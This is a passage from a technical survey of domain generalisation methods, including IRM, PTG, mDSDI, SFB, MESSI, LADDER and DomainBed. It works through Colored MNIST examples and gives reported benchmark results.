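They first considered penalising the distance between w and each domain's best classifier, but this measure is discontinuous. In their regression example, with features X₁ and c × X₂, the best weight on the second feature in the domain with variance 10 is about 0.91/c, which grows without limit as c approaches zero. At c = 0 the spurious feature is gone and the penalty disappears, but gradual training would meet ever larger penalties as c shrank. The derivative changes smoothly.

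The classifier has to stay fixed. Otherwise, a model could divide its features by ten and multiply the classifier's weights by ten, which would reduce the penalty by a factor of 100 without changing the predictions.

Under the square loss, with labels −1 and 1, the derivative is the average of φ² minus the average of Y × φ. A colour predictor that outputs c for red and −c for green has derivatives of c² − 0.8c and c² − 0.6c in the two training domains. Both are zero only if c is zero. At c = 0.7, they are −0.07 and +0.07. A shape predictor with outputs of ±0.5 has a derivative of 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0 in both domains.

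But the penalty on colour is small. The training losses add up to 0.51 for the colour predictor with c = 0.7 and 0.75 for the shape predictor, while the colour predictor's squared derivatives add up to 0.0098. Shape therefore has the lower total only if λ is above about 24.

Arjovsky and colleagues' network, trained with this penalty, reached 70.8% accuracy in the training domains and 66.9% in the unseen one, where ERM reached 17.1%. Kamath and colleagues point out that this comparison favours IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all domains, including the unseen one, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Selecting IRM's settings this way may partly explain why its accuracy was so much higher than in Zheng and Teng's test.

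### Where the gradient penalty fails

Kamath and colleagues show that a model can have a penalty of zero and still depend on colour. In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains, but 10% in the unseen domain. Among the predictors with zero penalty, the one with the lowest training loss gives an output whose sign depends on shape. The size of the output is about 0.96 when shape and colour agree and 0.29 when they conflict. The table compares these sizes with the best possible ones.

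| | Shape and colour agree | Shape and colour conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor chosen by the penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Best output where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Best output where colour agrees 75% of the time | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Best output in the unseen domain | 0 | 0.98 |

In both training domains, the outputs are too large when the two cues agree and too small when they conflict. The derivative shows only whether scaling all outputs by the same factor would help. Scaling down would improve the outputs that are too large and worsen those that are too small by the same amount, so the derivative is zero.

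Adding training domains does not necessarily help. Both averages in the derivative change linearly with colour's rate of agreement, so a predictor whose derivative is zero at two rates has a derivative of zero at every rate. Adding more domains in which colour agrees more than 72% of the time therefore does not change which predictor the penalty selects.

| Loss | ERM | Shape-only predictor | Predictor chosen by the penalty |
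|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees 80% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Colour agrees 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Unseen domain | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The penalty thus leads to a higher loss than ERM in the unseen domain. However, all three predictors follow shape in every conflict, so they make the same decisions and are right 90% of the time. The higher loss comes from how confident the predictions are, which matters if people use the predicted probabilities.

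Kamath and colleagues tested this example with neural networks on images and found the two methods about equal, so the disadvantage the theory predicts for the penalty did not appear. On the original domains of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 clearly had the lower loss in the unseen domain. But when they chose among its runs by the training objective alone, the selected model did notably worse in that domain than a predictor that always outputs 0.

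Sampling error makes λ harder to choose. Kamath and colleagues took three domains in which shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and changed the rates of agreement by at most half a percentage point, to imitate finite samples. With exact rates, the strict version of the penalty, which allows only derivatives of zero, finds the shape predictor. With the altered rates, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfies it. A smaller λ tolerates such errors but must still be large enough to outweigh the benefit of using colour, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

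### Failures of the constrained problem itself

Solving the original constrained problem exactly would not prevent every failure. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features X₁ and X₂ take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every domain, the best prediction from X₁ alone is 0.3 × X₁, and the best prediction from X₂ alone is 0.3 × X₂. Both rules are therefore invariant, but no invariant rule can use both features, because the label's relation to the pair changes between domains.

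The distribution of X₁ is fixed, while X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ differs between domains. The first rule's loss is always 0.47, and the second rule's loss is 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all training domains, IRM selects the second rule. In a new domain where θ is close to 1/3, the invariance still holds, but X₂ is almost always 0 and so rarely provides any information. The second rule's loss then approaches 0.5, the loss of always predicting 0.

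IRM has a different problem when labels have no noise. Ahuja and colleagues distinguish fully informative invariant features, which contain all the input's information about the label, from partially informative ones. Shape in Colored MNIST is only partially informative, since colour adds information about the random label flips. If shape determined the label exactly, a high digit would have the label 1 whatever its colour. A representation containing both shape and colour would then also meet IRM's condition, so the condition would no longer exclude colour.

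In a noise-free case with two binary features, any linear rule that gives the invariant feature more weight than the spurious one makes no mistakes in training, so it meets the condition if the loss counts mistakes. The earlier rule based on 2a + b is an example. Even infinitely many training domains of this kind would not narrow the choice among these rules. Ahuja and colleagues report that IRM did much better than ERM on the original Colored MNIST but no better on a noise-free variant. They believe that most datasets with human labels resemble the noise-free variant. If so, IRM's success on the original is weak evidence that it would help on such datasets.

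Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours representations with less information, to the invariance constraint. Suppose the invariant feature a is 0 or 1 equally often and the spurious feature b agrees with it 90% of the time. Then a alone carries 1 bit, and the pair carries about 1.47 bits. Either representation predicts the label perfectly, so the bottleneck favours a alone. They prove that the combination can succeed whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative about the label, provided that support overlap holds for those features.

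### Averaging over parameters

Shen and colleagues look for invariance in a network's weights instead of its features. Their method, Posterior Generalization (PTG), uses a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight. This distribution, the posterior, describes which values are plausible given the data.

Let ω stand for the weights. Training on one domain gives p(ω | D^c, D^v), because the data always contain both kinds of information. The aim is p(ω | D^c), the posterior given only the invariant information. By the rules of probability,

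p(ω | D^c) = ∫ p(ω | D^c, D^v) × p(D^v | D^c) dD^v.

If D^v is independent of D^c, then p(D^v | D^c) = p(D^v), so

p(ω | D^c) = ∫ p(ω | D^c, D^v) × p(D^v) dD^v.

The desired posterior is therefore the average of the single-domain posteriors over D^v. PTG approximates it by the average over the N training domains,

p(ω | D^c) ≈ (1/N) × [p(ω | D_1) + … + p(ω | D_N)],

and never has to identify D^c. It then replaces this mixture by a normal distribution whose mean is the average of the domains' means. The variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means.

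Suppose a weight has a posterior variance of 0.01 in each of two domains.

| Means in the two domains | Combined mean | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 |

When the domains nearly agree, the result is almost the same as either posterior. When they disagree, the variance grows about a hundredfold, so the weight becomes highly uncertain. The normal distribution is a poor summary in this case because its density is highest at 0, which is ten standard deviations from the mean in both domains.

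Averaging over D^v assumes that the training domains are sampled from a distribution over domains. Shen and colleagues define D^v so that its distribution can differ between domains, as it does when D^v is the agreement of individual images. For the average, each domain must instead have a single value of D^v, such as its overall rate of agreement, drawn from a distribution common to all domains. Three training domains give three such values. The average does not protect against a domain from outside this distribution.

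Averaging over D^v also does not remove its influence, as we can see in a linear model of Colored MNIST. Suppose the prediction is a weighted sum of shape and colour, each coded as −1 or 1, and that we find the best weights for each training domain separately by minimising the square loss on unlimited data.

| | Weight on shape | Weight on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Training domain with 90% agreement | 0.21 | 0.71 |
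| Training domain with 80% agreement | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation divided by average | 24% | 18% |

The averaged model follows colour whenever the two cues conflict, so it would be right only 10% of the time in the unseen domain. The weight on shape also varies more, relative to its size, than the weight on colour. Shape has the same relation to the label in both domains, but its best weight depends on how much colour contributes, so a stable weight is not a reliable sign of an invariant feature.

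### PTG in practice

If a separate deep network is trained on each domain, the same weight may detect an outline in one network and a background in another, so averaging the networks would be meaningless. PTG reduces this problem as follows.

1. Train one Bayesian network by ERM or another method, and make a copy of its feature extractor for each domain.
2. Update each copy on its own domain with a low learning rate, so that corresponding weights keep similar roles.
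3. Combine the copies' posteriors into one distribution for each weight.
4. Update the combined feature extractor and a classifier shared by all domains on the pooled data, then repeat from step 2.

PTG-Lite applies the same idea to ordinary networks, which have a single value for each weight. It averages the copies and removes any weight whose standard deviation across domains, divided by its average, exceeds a threshold such as 10%. It would keep a weight with the values 1 and 1.02 and remove one with the values 1 and −1. In the linear model of Colored MNIST, it would remove both weights at a threshold of 10%, and only the weight on shape at 20%.

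Shen and colleagues tested both versions on four image datasets with ResNet-18, a standard image network. The table gives the average accuracies they reported on unseen domains.

| Data | ERM | PTG-Lite | Bayesian network with ERM | PTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.8% | 83.0% | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| VLCS (four collections of photographs) | 75.7% | 75.9% | 74.0% | 76.1% |
| OfficeHome | 58.9% | 60.9% | 59.2% | 61.6% |
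| TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from four locations) | 41.7% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
| Average | 64.0% | 66.2% | 63.9% | 66.5% |

PTG's average was 2.5 percentage points above ERM's. CORAL, which aligns the covariances of the features, was the best of the other methods tested, at 64.3%. The Bayesian network alone did no better on average than the ordinary network, so the gain comes from the additional steps. PTG did worse than ERM on SUN09, one of the collections in VLCS (68.6% against 70.6%), and slightly worse on one TerraIncognita location. Its largest gain was on the sketches in PACS, from 71.4% to 80.6%, but the Bayesian network alone reached 78.6% there.

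With the larger network ResNet-50, PTG-Lite averaged 71.5% and PTG 71.0%, compared with 68.9% for ERM. For this comparison, Shen and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the original papers and used a version of PTG that needs less memory but is somewhat less accurate.

These gains do not show that PTG isolates invariant information. The method also averages several copies of a network and trains the network further, which could improve accuracy even if the copies did not correspond to domains. Training the copies on random parts of the pooled data would test this explanation. Shen and colleagues recommend at least three training domains and note that PTG fails if the initial network has not learned enough invariant information.

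## Deciding whether to keep domain-specific information

Most methods that separate invariant from specific information then discard the specific part. In Colored MNIST, ignoring colour lowers accuracy from 90% to 75% in one training domain but raises it from 10% to 75% in the unseen one.

A model can discard domain-specific information, use it in a new domain exactly as it did in training, or relearn how it relates to the label in that domain.

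### What an invariant representation loses

Bui and colleagues make the case for keeping specific information with a theorem about mutual information. I(A; Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label Y, in bits, for someone who learns A. They treat an input X₁ from one training domain and an input X₂ from another as two views of the same thing, such as a photograph and a sketch of a dog. The label information that X₁ adds to X₂ is

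ε = I(X₁; Y | X₂).

Let Z_I be the representation that keeps everything X₁ shares with X₂ and nothing else. The theorem states that

I(X₁; Y) = I(Z_I; Y) + ε,

so an invariant representation loses exactly ε bits of label information in the first domain.

For example, suppose the task is to tell dogs from fish, both equally common. The outline indicates the right animal in 75% of pictures. Photographs also have a background, which indicates the right animal in 90% of them, and the errors of the two cues are independent. Shape and colour have the same rates in one training domain of Colored MNIST. On photographs, the outline alone gives 0.19 bits of label information, while the outline and background together give 0.60 bits. A representation that keeps only the outline therefore loses ε = 0.41 bits on photographs.

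The loss equals ε only if the shared information can be read without error from either input, a condition missing from the theorem. Suppose each input consists of the name of its domain and a one-bit test reading, and each reading is independently wrong in 10% of cases. The reading in X₁ is what the inputs share, and keeping only that reading loses no label information. But ε is 0.21 bits, because a second, independent reading adds information about the label. The proof does not account for such cases because it assumes that X₂ fully determines the invariant features.

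A more important limitation is that the theorem covers only the training domains. If the background indicated the right animal in only 10% of the photographs in an unseen domain, it would still add 0.41 bits to the information from the outline, since a classifier fitted to that domain could use the background in reverse. A classifier that had learned to follow the background in training would be wrong 90% of the time. Mutual information measures what a classifier could gain from a feature if it knew how the feature relates to the label, but in domain generalisation the learner does not know this for the unseen domain.

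In their supplement, Bui and colleagues concede that domain-specific features are not guaranteed to help in the unseen domain, and can hurt if they are associated with a different class there. They consider this unlikely in practice because, for example, camels will remain more common in deserts than in fields.

### A network with two branches

Their method, mDSDI (meta-Domain Specific-Domain Invariant), computes two sets of features from each image.

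- The invariant branch learns features from which a discriminator cannot predict the domain.
- The specific branch learns features from which another network can predict the domain easily.
- A penalty pushes the covariance between the two sets towards zero, which is weaker than making them independent.
- A classifier predicts the label from both sets together.

Predicting the domain well does not make a feature useful for predicting the label in a new domain. Bui and colleagues therefore add a meta-learning step, which imitates the move to an unseen domain. The method sets one training domain aside, takes a trial training step on the others and measures the error on the domain it set aside. If w stands for the weights of the specific branch and the classifier, and f for the error, the quantity to minimise is

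f(w − ∇f(w, other domains), domain set aside).

Each training domain takes its turn. The invariant branch stays fixed during this step, because its features should not need to adapt.

To test the method, Bui and colleagues built Background-Colored-MNIST. It has three training domains of 1,000 images each, with red, green or blue digits. Within a domain, every class has its own background colour. The unseen domain has orange digits, and each class has a background similar to that of the same class in one of the training domains.

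| Version of the method | Accuracy in the unseen domain |
|---|---|
| Invariant branch only | 65.7% |
| Specific branch only | 70.7% |
| Specific branch only, with meta-learning | 75.3% |
| Both branches, no meta-learning | 80.4% |
| Both branches, no covariance penalty | 81.4% |
| Both branches, meta-learning on both | 82.1% |
| Full method | 89.7% |

Both branches together did much better than either alone, and every component contributed. But Bui and colleagues designed the unseen domain so that the backgrounds would help. If each background colour appears with only one digit in training, nearly every image in the unseen domain could be classified by its background colour alone. When they gave the digit 1 the yellow background that had belonged to the digit 2, accuracy on the digit 1 fell by 40%.

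The invariant branch's 65.7% is also low for features that are supposed to capture a digit's shape. On Rotated-MNIST, where all digits have a black background, mDSDI reached 98.0%, although with many more images. The experiment may therefore mainly show that background colour can make up for a poorly learned shape.

On seven standard datasets, mDSDI averaged 67.9% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for ERM and 67.5% for CORAL. Bui and colleagues attribute the gains to useful backgrounds, but the individual results only partly fit this explanation. They describe the backgrounds in TerraIncognita as unrelated to the animals, yet mDSDI gained 2.0 percentage points over ERM there. It gained 1.5 points on VLCS and 0.7 on PACS, where they consider the backgrounds informative. The figures for TerraIncognita are uncertain by more than a point, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. In the reversed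 domain of Colored MNIST, mDSDI was right 10.1% of the time, about the same as ERM.

### When invariant features determine the label

By contrast, the error bound of Wang, Bai and colleagues assumes that the invariant features fully determine the label. In general, the label information that specific features can add is limited by the uncertainty that the invariant ones leave:

I(Z_S; Y | Z_I) ≤ H(Y | Z_I),

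where Z_S stands for the specific features. If the invariant features determine the label, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the possible gain. In Colored MNIST, shape leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and colour removes 0.41 of them in the training domain with 90% agreement.

The assumption of Wang, Bai and colleagues suits data in which the object is clearly visible and people label it by looking at it. A cow in a sharp photograph is recognisable with or without grass around it. The assumption of Bui and colleagues suits data in which the invariant evidence is incomplete. For instance, a camera trap may record only a blurred shape at night, and knowing which animals live nearby would help to identify it.

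Even if the invariant features determine the label in principle, a learner trained on few images may not recognise them reliably, so it may benefit from domain-specific features too. More data or a better network would reduce this benefit, but neither would help with a blurred photograph.

### When the best rule differs between domains

Labels can also depend on the domain itself. Two people may read the same sentence and disagree about whether it is positive. If each person is a domain, no rule that uses only the sentence can give both of them the right label. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (first titled *A Tale of Two ERMs*), Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) use the term posterior drift for a substantial change in the relationship between inputs and labels across domains.

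The two ERMs differ in what the model receives. Ordinary ERM predicts from the input alone. Domain-informed ERM also receives a description M of the domain, such as the age of the person who assigned the label, or a sample of other texts by the same author. Zhu and colleagues compare the lowest error that each can reach on a random new domain. Their first theorem states that the description reduces this error by an amount between

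average of [γ(X, M) if the two best rules disagree, and 0 otherwise]

and the probability that the two rules disagree. The margin γ is the difference between the probabilities of the most likely and the second most likely label, given the input and the description.

In the version of the coloured cards with eight domains, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in seven domains and 10% of the time in the eighth, and both labels are equally common. A description that revealed whether the colours are reversed would raise the average accuracy from 80% to 90%. The margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in every domain, and the rules with and without the description disagree in one domain out of eight. The theorem therefore puts the gain between 0.8 × 1/8 (10 percentage points) and 1/8 (12.5 percentage points). With two labels, the gain always equals the lower limit.

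A second theorem guarantees a minimum gain for a class of problems. If the margin is always at least γ, and two descriptions drawn at random for the same input lead to different predictions with probability at least δ, the gain is at least γδ/2. For the cards, δ is 2 × 7/8 × 1/8, or about 22%, so the gain is at least 8.75 points.

If the same rule is best in all domains, a description of the domain cannot lower the minimum error. Zhu and colleagues suggest that most image benchmarks are like this, which would explain why ERM is hard to beat on them. A description can still help a model that is too limited to represent the best rule from the input alone.

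They tested these predictions on texts and images. In one dataset, 1,481 people rated the sentiment of 59,235 training sentences on a five-point scale, and the description is the rater's demographic profile. Another dataset contains Amazon reviews, and the description is 20 other reviews by the same customer. For PACS, the description is a phrase such as "a pencil sketch".

| Data | Ordinary ERM | With a description |
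|---|---|---|
| Sentiment ratings | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Amazon reviews by new customers | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, small DINOv2 image model | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| PACS, large DINOv2 image model | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| PACS, large CLIP image model | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The PACS results fit the theory, since the gain shrinks as the image model improves. The gain on the Amazon reviews is about as large as the 1.1-point margin of error on the 72.2% result.

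The 41-point gain on the sentiment ratings needs an independent check because it is so much larger than the others. D3G, an earlier method that also uses descriptions, reached only 54.2%. A detailed profile can almost identify a person, so if any people appeared in both the training and test data, a model could reuse what it had learned about them. Repeating the test with people known to be absent from the training data would show how much the demographic information contributes by itself.

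### Recalibrating specific features without labels

Often no description of the new domain is available that shows how colour relates to the label there. Unlabelled images from the domain may be enough to learn this relation if the model also has invariant features. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) propose Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), which uses the predictions from invariant features in place of labels to relearn how the specific features relate to the label in each new domain. They criticise mDSDI for using specific features the same way in every domain, which is unsafe when the relation between those features and the label changes.

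In Colored MNIST, SFB can start from a guess based on shape, which is right 75% of the time in every domain. In the unseen domain, colour agrees with this guess for 30% of the images, and one can measure this rate without any labels. Let a be the unknown rate at which colour agrees with the label. Colour agrees with the guess if both are right or both are wrong, so

0.75 × a + 0.25 × (1 − a) = 0.30,

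which gives a = 0.10. Colour therefore indicates the wrong label 90% of the time. Reversing the colour rule gives an accuracy of 90%, compared with 75% for shape. The method can thus outperform the guesses it learned from, because their errors are random with respect to colour and average out over many images.

Eastwood and colleagues prove a general version for two labels. If the guess is right for a share e₀ of the examples with label 0 and a share e₁ of those with label 1, then

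P(Y = 1 | colour) = [P(guess = 1 | colour) + e₀ − 1] / (e₀ + e₁ − 1).

For a red image in the unseen domain, this is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.10. The denominator is above zero whenever the guess contains any information about the label. The method estimates e₀ and e₁ from the invariant classifier's probabilities, so these probabilities must be accurate.

SFB then combines the two cues, multiplying their odds if the labels are equally common. For a red image of a high digit, shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for label 1 and colour gives odds of 1 to 9. The product is 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%, which is correct for such images. Without the correction, the colour odds would be 3 to 7, a probability of 30% instead of 10%. The product would then be 9 to 7, or 56%, so the model would follow shape in every such conflict and gain nothing from colour.

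The correction also magnifies sampling errors. With 100 unlabelled images, the measured agreement of 30% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which gives a standard error of 9 points for a. If the guess were right only 55% of the time, the denominator would be 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the standard error of a would be about 50 points.

The measured accuracies in the unseen domain of Colored MNIST are close to the calculated ones.

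| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% |
| IRM | 69.7% |
| SFB before adaptation | 70.6% |
| SFB after adaptation | 88.1% |
| Network trained on labelled images from the unseen domain | 89.9% |

Eastwood and colleagues repeated the adaptation several times with improved guesses. A single round without the correction or adjusted probabilities gave 78.0%. Adding only the correction raised this to 83.4%.

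They also varied how often colour agrees with the label. At 50% agreement, where colour is useless, SFB scored 69.2% and IRM 69.9%, so adaptation reduced accuracy only slightly when it could not help. The source of the guesses matters a great deal, however. In another test, at 10% agreement, an ERM model that retrained on its own predictions fell from 16.4% to 9.9% because those predictions already followed colour.

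On PACS, adaptation improved accuracy in all four domains by 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, SFB did no better than ERM or IRM. Eastwood and colleagues expect a benefit only where enforcing invariance already helps, and IRM had no advantage over ERM on these images.

### The independence that recalibration needs

The calculation assumes that shape and colour are independent among examples with the same label in the new domain. Without this assumption, one cannot infer how often colour predicts the label correctly from how often it agrees with shape.

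Suppose that in another domain, the person who coloured the images looked at the digit and not at the final label. Colour matches shape in 30% of the images, whatever the label. Shape is still right 75% of the time, so colour is right in

0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 40%

of cases. The unlabelled images have exactly the same distribution as in the unseen domain of Colored MNIST, so SFB again concludes that colour is right 10% of the time and reverses it. Its accuracy is then 60%, worse than the 75% it would get by ignoring colour. More unlabelled images would not reveal the mistake.

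In one simulation, Eastwood and colleagues deliberately violated the condition, but accuracy still rose from 74.9% to 88.6%. They suggest that the violation may be weak in the unseen domain, or that a weaker condition may be enough. Another explanation comes from how the simulation creates the specific feature. It flips the label at random, then combines the result with the invariant feature. A network that receives both features can undo this combination and recover the randomly flipped label, which is independent of the invariant feature given the true label. The condition therefore needs to hold only for some features that the network can compute, not for those in the original data.

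Real images rarely come with such a guarantee. In a photograph of a camel, poor light may blur both the outline and the desert behind it, so the two cues tend to fail together. They would then agree more often than independent cues with the same accuracies, and the method would overestimate how reliable the background is.

### Features that only some domains share

Domain-specific information can be shared by more than one domain. In PACS, photographs and paintings often have backgrounds that suggest what the object is, while cartoons and sketches usually have no background. If dogs appear in yards equally often in photographs and paintings, the background is class-conditionally invariant across these two domains but not across all four.

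Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, want to keep such features. They prove that requiring class-conditional invariance across more domains can reduce the label information in the best representation but cannot increase it, because each further domain adds a constraint and removes none. This holds provided the label information is measured on the same data in both cases.

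This reduction can help a model generalise. If the only training domain of Colored MNIST is the one where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, a representation may keep both shape and colour, which gives 0.60 bits of label information in that domain. Adding the second training domain excludes colour and leaves 0.19 bits. This is a loss under the theorem, but the model works in the unseen domain because colour is excluded. The theorem does not distinguish useful features that some domains share from misleading ones.

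The MESSI method uses several small networks, called experts, that share a feature extractor. For each image, a router assigns the experts weights that sum to 1, and the final representation is the weighted sum of their outputs. Each expert aligns the features of a class mainly between domains for which it receives high weights, so nobody has to specify in advance which domains to group. In the example from PACS, one expert could learn backgrounds from photographs and paintings while another learned outlines from all four domains.

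The weight for aligning domains i and j in a given expert is

σ(α × ρ_i) × σ(α × ρ_j),

where ρ_i is the average weight that the router gives this expert for the class in domain i, α is a positive constant and σ is a function that rises from 0.5 at zero towards 1. Even if the router never uses the expert for either domain, the alignment weight is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The method relaxes the requirement of invariance across all domains but does not remove it.

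Nguyen, Tran and colleagues report that MESSI is more accurate than strong earlier methods on standard benchmarks. They also found that, with a fixed training budget, the accuracy of methods that enforce invariance everywhere rose and then fell as the number of training domains grew, while MESSI's was more stable. These results fit their argument, but the router learns only from the training domains, so it may send images from a new domain to an expert whose features are misleading there. For example, a new collection of photographs of dogs on beaches would look like the training photographs but show the same class against different backgrounds.

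### Choosing among rules from the training domains

In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose LADDER, a method that uses domain-specific information to choose a prediction rule rather than as an input to the classifier. They assume that domains with similar styles have similar rules for predicting the label. For example, a camera trap in a cloudy forest may need a rule similar to the one used for another forest.

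1. Learn one set of features for predicting the label and another for the style of an image, then fix both.
2. Train a separate classifier for each training domain on the first set of features.
3. Record the distribution of style features in each training domain.
4. Measure the distance between each of these distributions and that of unlabelled images from the new domain.
5. Select the K nearest training domains and average the outputs of their classifiers, with weights proportional to exp(−distance/τ).

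If the two nearest domains are at distances 1 and 2 and τ is 1, their classifiers receive weights of 73% and 27%. A larger τ makes the weights more equal. The same weights apply to every image from the new domain, so an unusual background in one image hardly affects them.

Jiang and colleagues compare this with a model that adds a style term to each class's score. This term can make some classes more likely throughout a domain, but it cannot change how much an animal's outline counts. In their mathematical model, every additive predictor therefore has avoidable error when the rules differ between domains. An ordinary deep network may still avoid this error, because it can let one feature change the effect of another.

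They also limit the error of LADDER's rule for a new domain. One part of the limit comes from training the classifiers and another from estimating the style distributions. Both shrink with more data per domain. A third part is proportional to

(K/E)^(1/m),

where E is the number of training domains and m the number of dimensions along which style varies. For a fixed K, halving this part takes 2^m times as many training domains. That means twice as many if style varies only in brightness, but 32 times as many for five dimensions.

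LADDER's weak point is its assumption about style. In the coloured-card example, half the cards are red in every domain, whether or not the colours are reversed. The domains therefore have the same style but need opposite rules, so LADDER has no basis for choosing which rule to apply.

Jiang and colleagues report gains in simulations, on satellite images and on animal photographs from camera traps. Image collections like these suit the method because they contain groups of places with similar surroundings. With only three training domains, as in PACS, a new domain would often have no close neighbour.

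### Keep, discard or recalibrate

The next table compares the three options on versions of Colored MNIST with unlimited data. "Keep" means predicting from colour as in training, "discard" means predicting from shape alone, and "recalibrate" means using SFB's calculation. In the last column, colour depends on the digit's shape rather than the label, as in the example where SFB fails.

| | Colour is right 90% of the time | 50% | 10% | 40%, with colour following shape |
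|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Discard | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Recalibrate | 90% | 75% | 90% | 60% |

Keeping domain-specific information unchanged makes sense if its relation to the label rarely changes and good average accuracy is enough. Suppose colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in most future domains and 10% of the time in the rest. Keeping colour gives higher average accuracy than discarding it as long as the 10% domains make up less than 19% of the total.

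Discarding domain-specific information is the safer choice if its relation to the label may reverse, nobody has data from the new domain or a description of it, and performance matters in every domain. Discarding it loses little accuracy if the invariant features nearly determine the label and the model can recognise them well. It is a poor choice for subjective labels, where no single rule suits everyone.

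Recalibration requires unlabelled data from the new domain, so it goes beyond the strict definition of domain generalisation. It also requires an invariant predictor with accurate probabilities, and domain-specific features that are independent of the invariant ones given the label. One can check the result with a few labels. In the table, colour predicts the label correctly 10% of the time in one domain and 40% in another, although their unlabelled images look the same. With 50 labelled images, the standard error of this measured accuracy is at most 7 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell the two domains apart.

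## Testing whether the model generalises to an unseen domain

Keeping, discarding and recalibrating domain-specific information all depend on assumptions about unseen domains. To test such an assumption, researchers usually hold out one of the available domains, train on the others, and measure accuracy on the held-out domain. They repeat this with each domain in turn. The PACS dataset, for example, has four domains and so gives four results, including accuracy on sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons.

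### Choosing settings without the unseen domain

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the weight λ of an invariance penalty. In ordinary learning, one compares settings on validation data from the same distribution as the test data. Domain generalisation has no such data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three ways to choose the settings.

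- Training-domain validation: reserve part of each training domain and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the reserved parts. This assumes that the unseen domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation: train several times with the same settings, omitting a different training domain each time, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains. The final model then trains on all of them. This assumes a distribution over domains and aims for a good average.
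- Oracle selection: choose the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid test, because it uses data that the learner is not supposed to have.

Colored MNIST shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a method learns the shape rule with some settings and the colour rule with others, and the held-out domain is the one where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

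| Selection rule | Score of the colour rule | Score of the shape rule | Accuracy of the chosen rule in the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85% | 75% | 10% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 85% | 75% | 10% |
| Oracle | 10% | 75% | 75% |

A method that can learn shape therefore still fails if the rule for choosing its settings excludes the ones that let it learn shape. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without such a rule is incomplete.

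### DomainBed

Results published before 2020 were hard to compare because papers used different networks and different ways of choosing settings, which some did not explain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a shared software framework for testing domain generalisation methods. Its first version compared nine methods on seven image datasets, including DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in six styles. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices and trained 45,900 networks in total.

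The table gives average accuracies on held-out domains over all seven datasets.

| Selection rule | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 63.9% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.2% |

None of the other methods beat ERM by more than one percentage point under any selection rule. On four datasets, ERM also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more training images. They do not claim that the other methods can never do better.

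The selection rule alone changed ERM's average by 5.1 percentage points, about two thirds of which came from Colored MNIST. Bui and colleagues reported a smaller gain over ERM for mDSDI (1.3 points), as did Shen and colleagues for PTG (2.5 points).

The small number of domains adds uncertainty that the usual error margins leave out. DomainBed reports ERM's accuracy on PACS as 85.7% with a standard error of 0.5 points, which reflects only the random choices in training. Accuracy on the four held-out domains ranged from 78.0% to 97.8%. If we treat these domains as a random sample of all possible ones, the standard error of the average is about 4.6 points. Comparing two methods on the same domains can be more precise, but the comparison is still based on four domains.

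### What the average hides on Colored MNIST

With training-domain validation, all nine methods averaged between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST. The results for individual domains are very different, so these averages don't mean that the methods did slightly better than guessing on each domain. The columns below show how often colour agrees with the label in the held-out domain.

| Method and selection rule | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
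|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training-domain validation | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| IRM, training-domain validation | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| ERM, leave-one-domain-out | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| IRM, leave-one-domain-out | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| ERM, oracle | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM, oracle | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

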